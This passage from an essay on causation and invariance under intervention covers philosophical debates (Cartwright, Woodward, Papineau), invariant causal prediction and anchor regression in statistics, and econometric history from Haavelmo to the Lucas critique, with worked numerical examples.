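The mass can stay at r = 0 forever, or it can stay there until any time T and then move off with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is √r, as the equation of motion requires. Nothing sets the mass moving, and the theory gives no probability for when it will start. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes that every event has a cause, but not for Woodward, because his account does not require that and a push would still move the mass.

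Unlike Hume, Norton does not question inductive inference, and he regards causes as real in the sense that caloric is. Caloric was the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists identified with heat. No such fluid exists, but heat flowing along a metal bar behaves just like one, as long as none of it turns into work or any other form of energy. Norton thinks parts of the world likewise behave as if causes were fundamental.

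### Effective strategies

In the best-known reply to Russell, *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) argues that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is objective, and that laws about which things occur together are not enough to explain it. She begins with a letter from an insurance company, which wrote that people with its policies live longer on average, but that it would not be true to say she would live longer if she bought one. She also cites the French canal builders in Central America, who discovered that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading, whereas burying contaminated blankets was useless.

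Smoking and exercise show why. In these invented figures for heart disease, 80% of smokers exercise but only 20% of non-smokers do.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who do not | 35% | 30% |
| Everyone | 15% | 25% |

Smokers have less heart disease overall, yet smoking raises the risk by 5 percentage points in each group, so it would be a mistake to take up smoking to protect one's heart. Cartwright proposes that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where all the other causes of E are fixed. Because this condition itself refers to causes, it cannot reduce causation to probability. She concludes that two worlds could have the same laws of association but different causal laws. The original and reversed systems for blood pressure are an example, at least if those three quantities are the only ones that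 exist. Papineau would reply that further quantities could in principle distinguish the two systems.

Her argument shows that people need causal knowledge. A plain correlation is good for predicting what will follow an action but can be a bad basis for choosing one, as Papineau also says. However, the argument does not show that causes are part of fundamental physics. Norton can accept every fact about insurance and malaria without believing that they are, just as an engineer can rely on facts about heat flow without believing in caloric.

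### Acting from outside

Pearl and Woodward have suggested a way to agree with both Russell and Cartwright. Physicists can describe the whole universe, and nothing outside the universe can intervene on it. Other scientists study small systems that can be intervened on from outside. Reutlinger's *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?* quotes Pearl as writing that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Causal claims would then apply to open systems and not to the universe as a whole.

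Reutlinger has two good objections. The first is that an open system is one that its surroundings can influence, and "influence" is already a causal word. The argument also depends on the assumption that interventions change a system's future and not its past, which is part of what Russell's critics need to explain. The second objection is that Woodward requires only that interventions be logically possible, and it is logically possible for an extra particle to arrive and disturb a universe that in fact has no surroundings. By Woodward's own standard, then, causal claims could be true of the whole universe.

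The argument is more convincing as an account of where causal claims are useful. Russell observed that "A causes B" works when A and B form a practically isolated system, so that nothing likely to happen elsewhere will upset the sequence. An experimenter needs this isolation for the relation to hold long enough to study, and also needs some way to change A from outside. A ticket machine normally meets both requirements, since earthquakes that could disrupt it are rare and customers can decide whether to put in a penny.

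### Where the views part

Papineau wants to reduce causation to laws and probabilities, while Salmon wants to reduce it to conserved quantities. Lewis hoped to reduce it to what would have happened without the cause, using no causal notions. Woodward thinks Lewis's reduction is impossible, because what would have happened to an effect without one of its causes depends on which other causes were present. The invariance theorist therefore has less to explain causation with, but avoids the counterexamples that each reduction has met.

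The process view does little to explain the direction of causation. Salmon quotes Dowe's remark that the incoming and outgoing processes in an interaction are essentially interchangeable, so an exchange of momentum does not by itself show which event was the cause. Woodward's theory identifies the right direction but does not explain why causation has that direction. Papineau proposes an explanation that links the independence of noise terms to the statistical assumptions physicists use to explain why heat flows from hot to cold. He infers that causation disappears from a purely microscopic description.

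They also disagree about whether invariance under intervention defines causation or is a symptom of it. Papineau treats it as a symptom of a structure of laws, and Salmon as a symptom of a transmitted quantity. No ordinary experiment could settle this, because they all expect the same result when somebody holds a dial in place. Their views differ on a world containing only two hard particles, one of which hits the other and sets it moving. On the process view this is a clear case of causation, since momentum passes between the particles. Papineau denies that a world without any large-scale structure could be causal. Woodward can say that deflecting the first particle would have changed the motion of the second, but only if he gives up the argument that causal claims need a system with something outside it.

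## The statistical view: causes are predictors that hold across environments

A statistician can look for causes without deciding whether invariance defines causation or is only a symptom of it. The search relies on the weak thesis, that an outcome has the same relation to its causal parents in every environment that leaves its own structural equation alone. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this thesis into a method for finding causes, which Peters and colleagues presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 2016. If the causal parents always pass a test of invariance, a set of predictors that fails cannot be the full set of parents. A researcher can test every possible set and see which predictors appear in all the sets that pass. Bühlmann suggests that nobody had tried this earlier because invariance is hard to check without large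 data sets.

### Invariant causal prediction

The method, called invariant causal prediction, has four steps:

1. List every set of candidate predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome's relation to it is the same in all environments.
3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Report the predictors that belong to every remaining set.

In a linear system, a set of candidate predictors passes if a regression on it has the same weights in every environment and its residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, have the same distribution. The empty set passes if the outcome itself has the same distribution everywhere. Peters and colleagues propose two tests. One is to fit the regression to all the environments except one and check its predictions in the one left out. A quicker test is to fit a single regression to all the data and check whether the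 residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. Ten candidates form 1,024 sets and thirty form more than a billion, so researchers with many candidates first use ordinary regression to shortlist them.

The barometer example has two candidates, air pressure A and the dial B, and therefore four sets. Let e, the other influences on storms S, have variance 1. The first three rows below are the environments from the original example. The fourth is a town on an exposed coast with a good barometer, where A has variance 4.

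| Environment | Empty set: variance of S | {B}: slope, leftover variance | {A}: slope, leftover variance | {A, B}: weights, leftover variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good barometer | 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 2 and 0, 1 |
| Poorer barometer | 5 | 0.5, 4 | 2, 1 | 2 and 0, 1 |
| Dial nailed at random values | 5 | 0, 5 | 2, 1 | 2 and 0, 1 |
| Exposed coast | 17 | 1.6, 4.2 | 2, 1 | 2 and 0, 1 |
| Same in the first three? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
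| Same in all four? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Changing the barometer does not affect storms, so in the first three environments the empty set passes along with {A} and {A, B}. These three sets have no predictor in common, so the method returns nothing. This is reasonable, because pressure varied in the same way in all three environments. On the coast, storms vary much more and the empty set fails. {A, B} still passes because the regression gives the barometer a weight of zero, but A is the only predictor in both remaining sets, so the method returns A.

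### What the method guarantees

Peters and colleagues prove that if the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that everything the method reports is a causal parent. The full set of causal parents is invariant, so the test accepts it with at least 95% probability. When it does, everything the method reports is a causal parent, because the method reports only predictors that belong to every accepted set. The guarantee depends only on the test of this one set, so it holds however many sets the researcher tests. A shortlist of predictors weakens the guarantee because it may leave out a causal parent.

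The guarantee limits false reports but not omissions, so a method that never reported a cause would satisfy it. How many causes the method finds depends on the environments. Researchers don't have to know which variables differ between environments, or why. They can also merge environments without raising the risk of a false report, though they may find fewer causes.

They can even split a single dataset into environments, if the variable they split it by is not an effect of the outcome. Dividing days into stormy and calm ones would not work, because even the relation between storms and air pressure would differ between the two groups. Peters and colleagues used data on 4,739 American pupils to ask what causes people to get a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more than ten miles away. Of 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. Only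 two predictors had an effect clearly different from zero. A high test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely. The analysis assumes that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree, which is debatable because pupils who live near a college can save money by staying at home.

### When the outcome's own equation changes

The most important assumption is that no environment intervenes on the outcome. Suppose one town seeds its clouds, which makes storms there less predictable from air pressure. The leftovers from {A} have a larger variance in that town, so {A} fails, and {A, B} fails too. In most such cases no set passes and the method identifies no causes, so the researcher misses a real cause rather than accepting a false one.

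A coincidence can cause a worse error. Suppose the seeding raises the variance of e to 2, and the town is so sheltered that A has a variance of only ½. If the errors of the town's barometer also have variance ½, the slope of S on B is 1 and the leftover variance is 3, exactly as with the good barometer elsewhere. If these are the only two environments, {B} is the only set that passes, and the method wrongly identifies the barometer as a cause of storms.

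If researchers believe that interventions on the outcome are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest keeping any set that is invariant in all but a few environments. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, look for a different kind of invariance instead. In their example,

Y = aX₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + X₁ + noise

where a differs between environments, and X₁, X₂ and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best prediction of Y from all three predictors is

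½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃

which is no use in a new environment where nobody has measured Y, because a is unknown. But a regression of X₃ on X₁ and X₂ does not require Y, and it gives M = (a + 1)X₁ + X₂. The best prediction of Y is therefore also

½M − X₁ + ½X₃

with the same weights everywhere. X₃ is an effect of Y, so it contains information about how the equation for Y has changed. This approach needs linear equations and at least one measured effect of the outcome, and this particular formula fails if the noise in Y changes its variance. It is also a way of predicting Y, not of finding its causes.

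### Which environments are enough?

Identifiability theorems state when unlimited data would determine the right answer. For linear systems with normally distributed errors, Peters and colleagues prove that their method finds every causal parent if each variable except the outcome has an environment in which it is the only variable intervened on. Each intervention can either set the variable to a value other than its usual mean or change the variance of its error. One extra environment is also enough if it multiplies every predictor's error by a random factor.

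Sometimes a single intervention is enough. The youngest parent is the one that does not cause any other parent, even indirectly. If all the other parents are direct causes of it, then intervening on it reveals every parent, except when the coefficients happen to have special values. In the barometer example, air pressure is the only parent, so the good barometer and the exposed coast are enough. Altering the barometer only helps to rule it out as a parent.

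In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the whole causal graph, not just the parents of one outcome. The graph must be acyclic, meaning it has no feedback loops, but the equations may have almost any nonlinear form. Some earlier results needed more environments as the number of variables grew, while others assumed normally distributed errors.

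The proof uses the slope of the log probability density with respect to each variable, and subtracts the slope in each of two auxiliary environments from the slope in the base environment. If X₁ causes X₂, each difference for X₂ is the product of a factor from the mechanism and a factor that depends only on X₂'s own error. The mechanism is the same in both auxiliary environments, so dividing one difference by the other cancels its factor. The resulting ratio depends only on X₂'s error and is therefore independent of X₁. The ratio for X₁ depends on both errors, so it is not independent of X₂. This asymmetry shows which variable is the cause.

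Montagna and Locatello's theorem rests on strong assumptions. No hidden variable may be a common cause of two measured ones, the errors must be independent, and it must be possible in principle to work out the errors from the measured variables. The theorem also needs a version of faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation. The distribution of every variable's error must change between environments, and the changes must not line up in certain special ways. Invariant causal prediction instead requires the distribution of the outcome's error to stay the same, so it will usually return no causes on data that meet the theorem's assumptions. Montagna and Locatello have tested their algorithm only on synthetic data.

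### Effects that cancel

Peters and colleagues give an example in which their method misses two real causes:

Y = P + Q + noise

Q = −P + noise

Raising P by 1 raises Y by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through Q. Suppose the first environment is undisturbed, P is held at 0 in the second, and Q is held at 0 in the third. Suppose also that P, when not held fixed, has the same distribution as the noise in Q. Then Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and the method identifies no causes. If Q were held at 3 instead of 0, the average of Y would rise and the empty set would fail the test.

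Cancelling effects are more dangerous for anyone who picks one invariant set and relies on it. In an example from Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*,

X₂ = X₁ + noise

X₃ = aX₁ + bX₂ + noise

Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise

The slope of Y on X₁ alone is 1 + a + b. If b = −a in every training environment, the slope is always 1, however much a and b vary, but it becomes 2 in a new environment where a + b = 1. (The paper names X₂ as the misleading predictor, but the slope on X₂ is 1 + b/2, which already varies in training.) Invariant causal prediction would not report X₁, because X₁ is not in the set of true parents, {X₂, X₃}, which is also invariant. A forecaster who chose the smallest set with a stable slope would choose X₁.

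Exact cancellation may be rare outside control systems, such as the tank with a float valve, but near-cancellation is not. Parulekar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a large share of linear systems come so close to violating faithfulness that limited data can't be used to distinguish them from systems that do violate it. They therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, one that doesn't cover every possible intervention. They assume that the training environments and the new one are drawn at random from the same collection of interventions, so a cancellation that holds throughout training will probably hold in the new environment too.

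Their result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. With n predictors, a number of training environments proportional to n⁴/δ is enough for every approximately invariant set to remain so in a new environment with probability 1 − δ. For ten predictors and a 5% chance of failure, n⁴/δ is 200,000, far more environments than most researchers will ever have. The number needed does not grow with n if the interventions only affect a few fixed variables, each with few causes. The bound is a worst case, and in simulations most approximately invariant sets carried over to most new environments. But it does not cover kinds of intervention absent from the original collection.

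### Similar environments and hidden causes

If all the environments are identical, every regression is invariant, including one on spurious predictors. Invariant causal prediction then identifies no causes, because the empty set passes too. It also identifies none in the ten towns where the slope of S on B was always 1. The other influences on storms differ between those towns, which changes the residuals, so every set fails. A test that compared only slopes would pass {B}.

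Hidden causes are harder to deal with. Suppose that humidity H affects both air pressure and storms and nobody records it, while W, the strength of weather fronts, affects storms only through the pressure:

A = W + H

S = 2A + H + e

Let H have variance 1, and let W have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The slope of S on A is 2.5 in the first environment and 2.2 in the second, so {A} fails even though A is the only measured direct cause. {W} passes, with a slope of 2. {W, A} also passes, because H = A − W and so S = 3A − W + e. The method reports W, which is an indirect cause of storms. Peters and colleagues prove that if faithfulness holds, then even with hidden common causes the method reports only direct or indirect causes, with the usual probability.

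An invariant equation can still have the wrong weights. The equation S = 3A − W + e is invariant in both environments, but raising the pressure drop by 1 would strengthen storms by 2, not 3. An environment where something else set A would reveal the error. Peters and colleagues outline a version of the method that allows for hidden causes by searching over possible weights instead of using regression, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

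### Protection against the worst case

Bühlmann describes causality in terms of worst-case error. The causal weights in a linear rule are those that minimize its largest average squared error across all environments, observed or not, that may change the predictors in any way but leave the outcome's equation unchanged. This description does not involve searching through sets of predictors.

The barometer example shows why. With a weight of 2 on the pressure and 0 on the dial, the error comes only from e and is the same in every environment. A rule that gave the dial a weight of 0.1 would miss by about 100 if somebody set the dial at 1,000. If any weight differs from its causal value, some intervention can make the error arbitrarily large. The outcome's structural equation determines which environments count, so this doesn't reduce causation to prediction.

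In practice, nobody sets dials at 1,000. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, argue that causal weights are too cautious when shifts are moderate, since they give up useful information to guard against changes that will never happen. Their method starts from a variable, the anchor, that differs between environments and that nothing else in the system affects. It divides each leftover into a part that the anchor predicts and the rest, and chooses the weights that minimize

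(average square of the rest) + γ × (average square of the anchor's part)

When γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the leftovers have to become uncorrelated with the anchor.

Suppose that a forecaster can see only the dial, and that half the barometers in the data read 1 too high and half 1 too low. With a slope of b on the dial and this offset as the anchor, the quantity to minimize is

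(2 − b)² + b² + γb²

plus the variance of e, which b does not affect. The minimum is at b = 2/(2 + γ). Ordinary regression gives ⅔ and γ = 4 gives ⅓. As γ grows without limit, b approaches 0, which is the true effect of the dial on storms.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any weights, this quantity equals the largest average squared error over shifts whose variance is at most γ times the variance of the anchor's shifts in the data. Setting γ to 4 therefore protects against offsets of up to 2. The table gives average squared errors without the part due to e.

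| Offset of the new barometer | Ordinary regression, b = ⅔ | γ = 4, b = ⅓ | Causal weight, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The theorem still holds if the anchor affects the outcome directly, which invariant causal prediction does not allow. In that case, the weights may not be causal, however large γ is. Bühlmann calls a variable "diluted causal" if it keeps a nonzero weight as γ grows without limit, but such a variable need not be a cause. If the towns whose barometers read 1 too high also had storms stronger by 1, the limiting slope on the dial would be 1. The dial would then be diluted causal, even though moving it would not change the weather. The rule is robust to larger differences of the kind already in the data, but not to someone moving the dial by itself.

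Bühlmann also adapted the method to machine-learning models such as random forests, which average many decision trees. In three of four simulated settings, the adapted forests had median errors 13% to 29% lower than ordinary ones on shifted data. In the fourth, the median error doubled, because forests cannot extend a linear trend beyond the range of their data. Fitting a linear model before each forest fixed this.

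### Tests against known answers

*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a comment on the original paper, points out that researchers can rarely check a causal discovery using the data at hand. Simulations allow such a check. Peters and colleagues ran their method on 100 kinds of simulated linear system, 1,000 times each, and it reported false causes in no more than about 5% of runs, as intended. Every rival method had error rates of 40% or more in some systems. But their method was the best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 systems, while a rival that exploits non-normal errors was the best in 54.

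They also used real measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. The ordinary yeast was one environment and the deletion strains together were the other. To predict what deleting a gene would do, the researchers left out the third of the strains that included that deletion. They counted a prediction as correct if the deletion pushed the target gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast.

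Six of the method's eight checkable predictions were correct. A random guess had a 9.2% chance of being right, so the chance of more than four correct in eight guesses was less than one in a thousand. For each of four rival methods, at most two of the eight strongest predictions were correct. The result depended on the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

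This is good evidence that invariance helps to find causes, but the test counts indirect causes as correct, and the method found very few effects. The deletions could check about nine million pairs of genes, and the 9.2% figure implies that more than 800,000 of these were real effects. The guarantee also held up poorly. Peters and colleagues chose the significance level to give a 99% chance of no false reports if their assumptions held, but the test counted two reports as false. Their possible explanations include hidden causes, deletions that disturb other parts of the cell, and real effects that the 1% criterion missed.

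Physical equipment gives more certain answers than cells do. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes a wind tunnel and a light tunnel in which a computer controls fans, lamps and polarizing filters and records sensor readings. The physics is well understood, and randomized experiments support the causal graphs. In one test, Gamella and colleagues used regression to predict a light sensor's reading, whose causal parents are the brightness settings of the red, green and blue light. They then changed the lamp, the sensors' settings and the angle of a filter. The regression on the three brightness settings alone had the most stable error. Adding other variables improved predictions on data like the training data, but made them worse wherever a change affected those variables. Always predicting the average reading gave a constant error except when the brightness changed,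 just as the empty set in the barometer example failed only when the air pressure changed.

These results confirm that causal parents give stable predictions, but Gamella and colleagues took the parents from the known graph and did not test invariant causal prediction. Methods that had to discover the graph did much less well. Two of them found the strong linear effects of the light settings but did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the filters and the weak effects of some small lamps. A third did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel data, although it was designed for data recorded over time, as these were. The wind tunnel can also adjust its fans to keep the pressure constant, so researchers can use it to test methods on effects that cancel by design.

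## Do economic relations survive a change of policy?

Economists asked which fitted relations would survive an intervention because governments wanted to use such relations to choose policies. Statisticians built methods around the question only decades later. In the 1930s, the League of Nations employed the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen to build statistical models of the business cycle. Ehrenfreund's *Laws and Models at the League of Nations* describes the dispute that followed. Tinbergen's coefficients measured how strongly one quantity responded to another, and John Maynard Keynes saw no reason why they should not be different every year. Tinbergen replied that a coefficient might change for a definite reason, such as a less equal distribution of income, but he thought quantitative economics would be impossible if coefficients changed merely by chance.

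Tinbergen also tested his model of the United States on a real change of policy. He kept the coefficients the same before and after Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, and found that the economy had done worse than the model predicted. Taken at face value, this meant the New Deal had prolonged the depression. Tinbergen suggested instead that businessmen had misunderstood the policies and lost confidence. An American economist in Geneva thought the banking crisis of 1931 and 1932 had already altered the structure of the economy. The comparison could measure the effect of the New Deal only if the other relations in the model had stayed the same, and the size of the model's error could not show whether they had.

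Tinbergen used some of the statistical techniques of the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who admired the work more than Keynes did. In a 1938 memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, Frisch called it perhaps the most important recent advance in the study of business cycles. But he denied that it tested any theory, because Tinbergen assumed that relations fitted to data were the same kind of relations as those in economic theory. As Ehrenfreund explains, Frisch thought that anyone who wanted to change the structure of an economy needed to know its more permanent causal relations, which he called autonomous.

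### Haavelmo's car

Trygve Haavelmo, who had been Frisch's assistant, turned this idea into a definition. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo 1944) explains it with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road might show a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. A driver could rely on this relation, but it would fail once a working part wore out or was replaced. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. The relation between pedal and speed has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding. It is still causal by Woodward's test, since pressing the pedal makes the car go faster.

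To define autonomy, Haavelmo imagines the class of all structures that might describe an economy in any situation likely to arise. A structure is a complete system of relations, including how people save, how firms produce and what the law allows. A relation is autonomous with respect to the structures in which it holds, and it is more autonomous when those structures make up a larger share of the class. This requires some way to measure that share. Haavelmo suggests that the measure might reflect the structures' "importance" or "credibility", so two economists who disagree about what is likely to change could rank the same relations differently.

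A relation is confluent, in the term Haavelmo uses, if it follows from two or more others. One of his examples involves banks. The normal interest rate is the rate at which firms want to borrow exactly as much as people save. To add some numbers, suppose that

excess lending = −2 × (bank rate − normal rate)

yearly rise in prices = ½ × excess lending

and that banks protect themselves by raising their rate by ¼ of a point a year for each unit of excess lending. When the bank rate is 2 points below normal, excess lending is 4, prices rise by 2 a year and the bank rate rises by 1 point a year. As long as banks keep to this habit, prices rise by 2 whenever the rate rises by 1 point.

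An official who trusted those records might try to raise prices by ordering a higher rate. But if the banks have to keep their rate 1 point above normal, excess lending is −2 and prices fall by 1 a year. The first two equations still hold. The relation between prices and the rate fails because it also depended on the banks' habit, which the order overrides.

Haavelmo's claim that a confluent relation can never be more autonomous than the relations behind it is a good rule of thumb, but it does not follow from his definition of autonomy. In the tank with a float valve, the steady depth of 4 results from the valve, the tap and the drain together. Widening the drain changes the equation for the outflow but leaves the depth at 4.

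### Why simple relations break

Haavelmo observes that economists often find that a few variables fit the data as well as a complicated theory does, and then see the simple relation fail on new data. The variables may have moved together in the past only because of something like the banks' habit. The relation may also omit a factor that has a large potential influence but has hardly varied. The omission does no harm until that factor changes, as with the drain in the tank. Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, see this as an important limit on passive observation compared with experiment, because records cannot show the effect of a variable that never changed.

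Haavelmo thought that no formal procedure could distinguish autonomous relations from confluent ones. He believed that finding the autonomous ones takes intuition and factual knowledge, and concluded that "it is an art". Even a successful economist would find only relations that were more autonomous than others, since any system might follow from a still more basic one. Haavelmo was perhaps too pessimistic about the data. If the banks had changed their habit at some point in the records, the relation between prices and the rate would have changed too, just as the slope for the barometer changed when the forecaster's office bought a poorer one. An economist would still have to think of looking for that change.

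*Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics* (Qin, 2014) traces how the two concepts disappeared from textbooks. Qin blames the textbooks' practice of assuming from the start that a theoretical model is the correct structure, which leaves no need to ask how autonomous its relations are.

### Haavelmo and Wold on what stays the same

In *Structural Models and Econometrics*, which he presented in 1954 and which remained unpublished until 2015, Haavelmo considers a government that plans to fix the price of a commodity. It has records only from a free market. Let y be the quantity people buy and p the price, both measured from their averages, and suppose that under fixed prices

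y = −p + u

where u is random and has nothing to do with the price. In the free market, news such as a threat of war affects both sellers and buyers. Call its effect w, and let v₁ and v₂ be the other influences on buyers and sellers:

price this month = ½ × price last month + v₂ + w

y = −p + v₁ + w

If w and v₁ have variance 1 and v₂ has variance ½, the price has variance 2, and its covariance with purchases is −2 + 1 = −1. The slope of purchases on price is therefore −½. If the government raised the price by 1, purchases would fall by 1, but an economist who relied on this slope would expect them to fall by only ½.

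We can still get the right number from the market data, because last month's price affects this month's but is unrelated to this month's news. Last month's price has a covariance of −1 with purchases and 1 with this month's price, and dividing the first by the second gives −1. Haavelmo saw nothing mysterious in using one model for the data and another for the policy, as long as they share the parameter of interest.

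The Swedish statistician Herman Wold was not convinced. He and Haavelmo argued again in a discussion of Wold's *Toward a verdict on macroeconomic simultaneous equations* (1965), which appears in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. Haavelmo suggested that a parameter, rather than the expected value of one variable given another, may link the past to a new economic regime. Wold found this unclear and asked what the right-hand side of y = βx could be except the expected value of y for a given x. He added that such expected values are sometimes invariant themselves.

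They are, as with storms and air pressure. But in the commodity market, expected purchases fall by ½ for each unit of price under one regime and by 1 under the other, while the coefficient of −1 appears in both. Haavelmo was right that the two can differ. Wold made a better point earlier in the *Study week* discussion, which was that economists who want to use a model to forecast the results of a new policy should have evidence that includes some earlier changes in policy.

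### The Lucas critique

According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, the economist Jacob Marschak took up Haavelmo's discussion of autonomy, but most others neglected it until the 1970s. It became a major concern with Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which credited Marschak but not Haavelmo. Lucas gave a reason to expect changes of policy in particular to upset fitted relations. People's decisions depend on their expectations, which depend on how policymakers behave.

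A small model shows the problem. Let y be output, as a percentage above its normal level, π the inflation rate and πᵉ the inflation rate that people expected. Suppose that firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected:

y = π − πᵉ

If the central bank aims for 2% inflation and hits it on average, people expect 2%. The records of output y and inflation π then fit the equation y = π − 2, which predicts output of 3 at 5% inflation. Suppose the central bank raises its target to 5% to get that output.

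| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output promised | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, on average | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New policy, first year | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| People have adjusted halfway | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| People have adjusted fully | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Once people expect 5% inflation, the new records fit y = π − 5 and average output returns to normal, so the central bank has raised inflation without a lasting gain in output.

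This is consistent with the claim that causal relations survive intervention, because y = π − πᵉ holds in every row. The fitted relation also correctly implies that an unexpected extra point of inflation raises output by 1 under either policy. Its domain of invariance includes surprises under a settled policy but not a change of policy.

The same model can explain how economists could forecast well with relations that were useless for choosing policies. Lucas noted that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted the constant term after a run of errors in one direction. Suppose that people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year. A forecaster who starts with y = π − 2 is right in the first year of the new policy and too high by 1.5 in the second. If she then lowers the constant each year by her last error, she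 is too high by 0.75 in the third year and by about 0.4 in the fourth. Her forecasts keep improving, even though the permanent gain predicted by the original equation never occurs.

Lucas also discusses consumption, using Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, the steady income they can expect in the long run, and that temporary gains and losses hardly affect their spending. Suppose the share is 0.9, and the permanent and temporary parts of income are independent and have equal variance. The slope of spending on current income is then 0.9 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.45. If a new policy triples the variance of temporary income, the slope falls to 0.9 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.225. The arithmetic is the same as for the poorer barometer, since current income is a noisy measure of permanent income. A government that relied on the first slope would expect a one-off payment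 of 100 to raise spending by 45, but in this theory the payment would raise spending by almost nothing.

Lucas concluded that simulations with the main econometric models could provide no useful information about alternative policies. This conclusion goes further than his argument. The fitted relation in the table is right about the first year and half right about the change in output at the halfway stage, and Lucas thought that people usually adapt slowly. He also accepted that some coefficients drift for other reasons, such as technological change. His argument shows that a fitted relation can fail when policy changes, but economists have to find out case by case how badly and how soon it fails.

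Most economists concluded from Lucas's critique that they should base models on what they call deep parameters. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) describes these as reflecting people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. Economists hope that a change in monetary policy will not change these three things. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* took a less drastic approach, keeping existing models but letting people's expectations respond to the policy in each simulation.

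### Evidence from real changes of policy

The usual evidence for Lucas is the Phillips curve, a relation in which inflation is higher when unemployment is lower. Unemployment in the United States was close to 6% in both 1963 and 1979, but inflation rose from about 1% in 1963 to 11% in 1979. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the relation would shift if governments tried to exploit it, which is stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, which could have raised both inflation and unemployment regardless of what people expected. Keynesian economists often accepted the logic of Lucas's critique but doubted that it explained much of what had happened.

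A more systematic test uses super-exogeneity, which Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced in *Exogeneity* (1983). Roughly, a policy variable is super-exogenous for an equation if economists can estimate the equation without also modelling how policymakers set the variable, and if the equation's coefficients stay the same when policymakers start to set it differently. To test this, a researcher looks for dates when policymakers changed their behaviour and checks whether the equation changed as well. In the example, average inflation moves from 2 to 5 and the constant in the output equation moves from −2 to −5, so inflation fails the test. The reasoning resembles that of invariant causal prediction, with periods of different policy as the environments, except that the researcher tests only one equation, chosen beforehand.

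In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the large literature that cites Lucas and found almost no empirical demonstration that his critique applied to a particular estimated equation. They also found studies in which equations had passed tests of super-exogeneity. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that every change of policy makes fitted relations useless.

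The tests can easily miss a real shift, however. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which people did adjust to policy, and found that tests of super-exogeneity often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length. Small changes of policy make detection harder still. Suppose that random errors with a standard deviation of 2 also affect output, that each policy lasts 20 years, and that the researcher knows the slope is 1. The estimated change in the constant then has a standard error of

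2 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.63

A rise in inflation from 2% to 5% shifts the constant by 3, nearly five standard errors, so the test would almost certainly detect the shift. A rise from 2% to 2.5% shifts it by only 0.5, less than one standard error. An equation that has passed the test after small changes may therefore still fail after a large one.

Models built on deep parameters have had this problem too. Many of them assume that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its prices in any quarter. If that chance is ¼, prices last a year on average. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let such parameters drift when they fitted a model to American data. The price-setting parameters did drift, and their movements were correlated with inflation. A natural explanation is that waiting a year to change a price costs a firm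 more when inflation is high. The supposedly fixed chance would then result from firms' decisions, and a policy that changed inflation could change it too. Haavelmo's remark about still more basic systems would lead us to expect this. The finding shows that economists may call a parameter deep when it shifts with policy, but it doesn't show that tastes and technology themselves shift.

### How much structure does a policy question need?

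Marschak had a different answer to the problem, which he set out in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953). Some policy questions require only part of the structure, or a combination of its parameters, and economists can answer them without knowing the rest. He used the example of a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. With invented numbers, suppose that the monopolist can sell q units at a price of 10 − q, that each unit costs 2 to make, and that the tax is t. Profit is (8 − t − q)q, which is greatest when

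q = 4 − t/2

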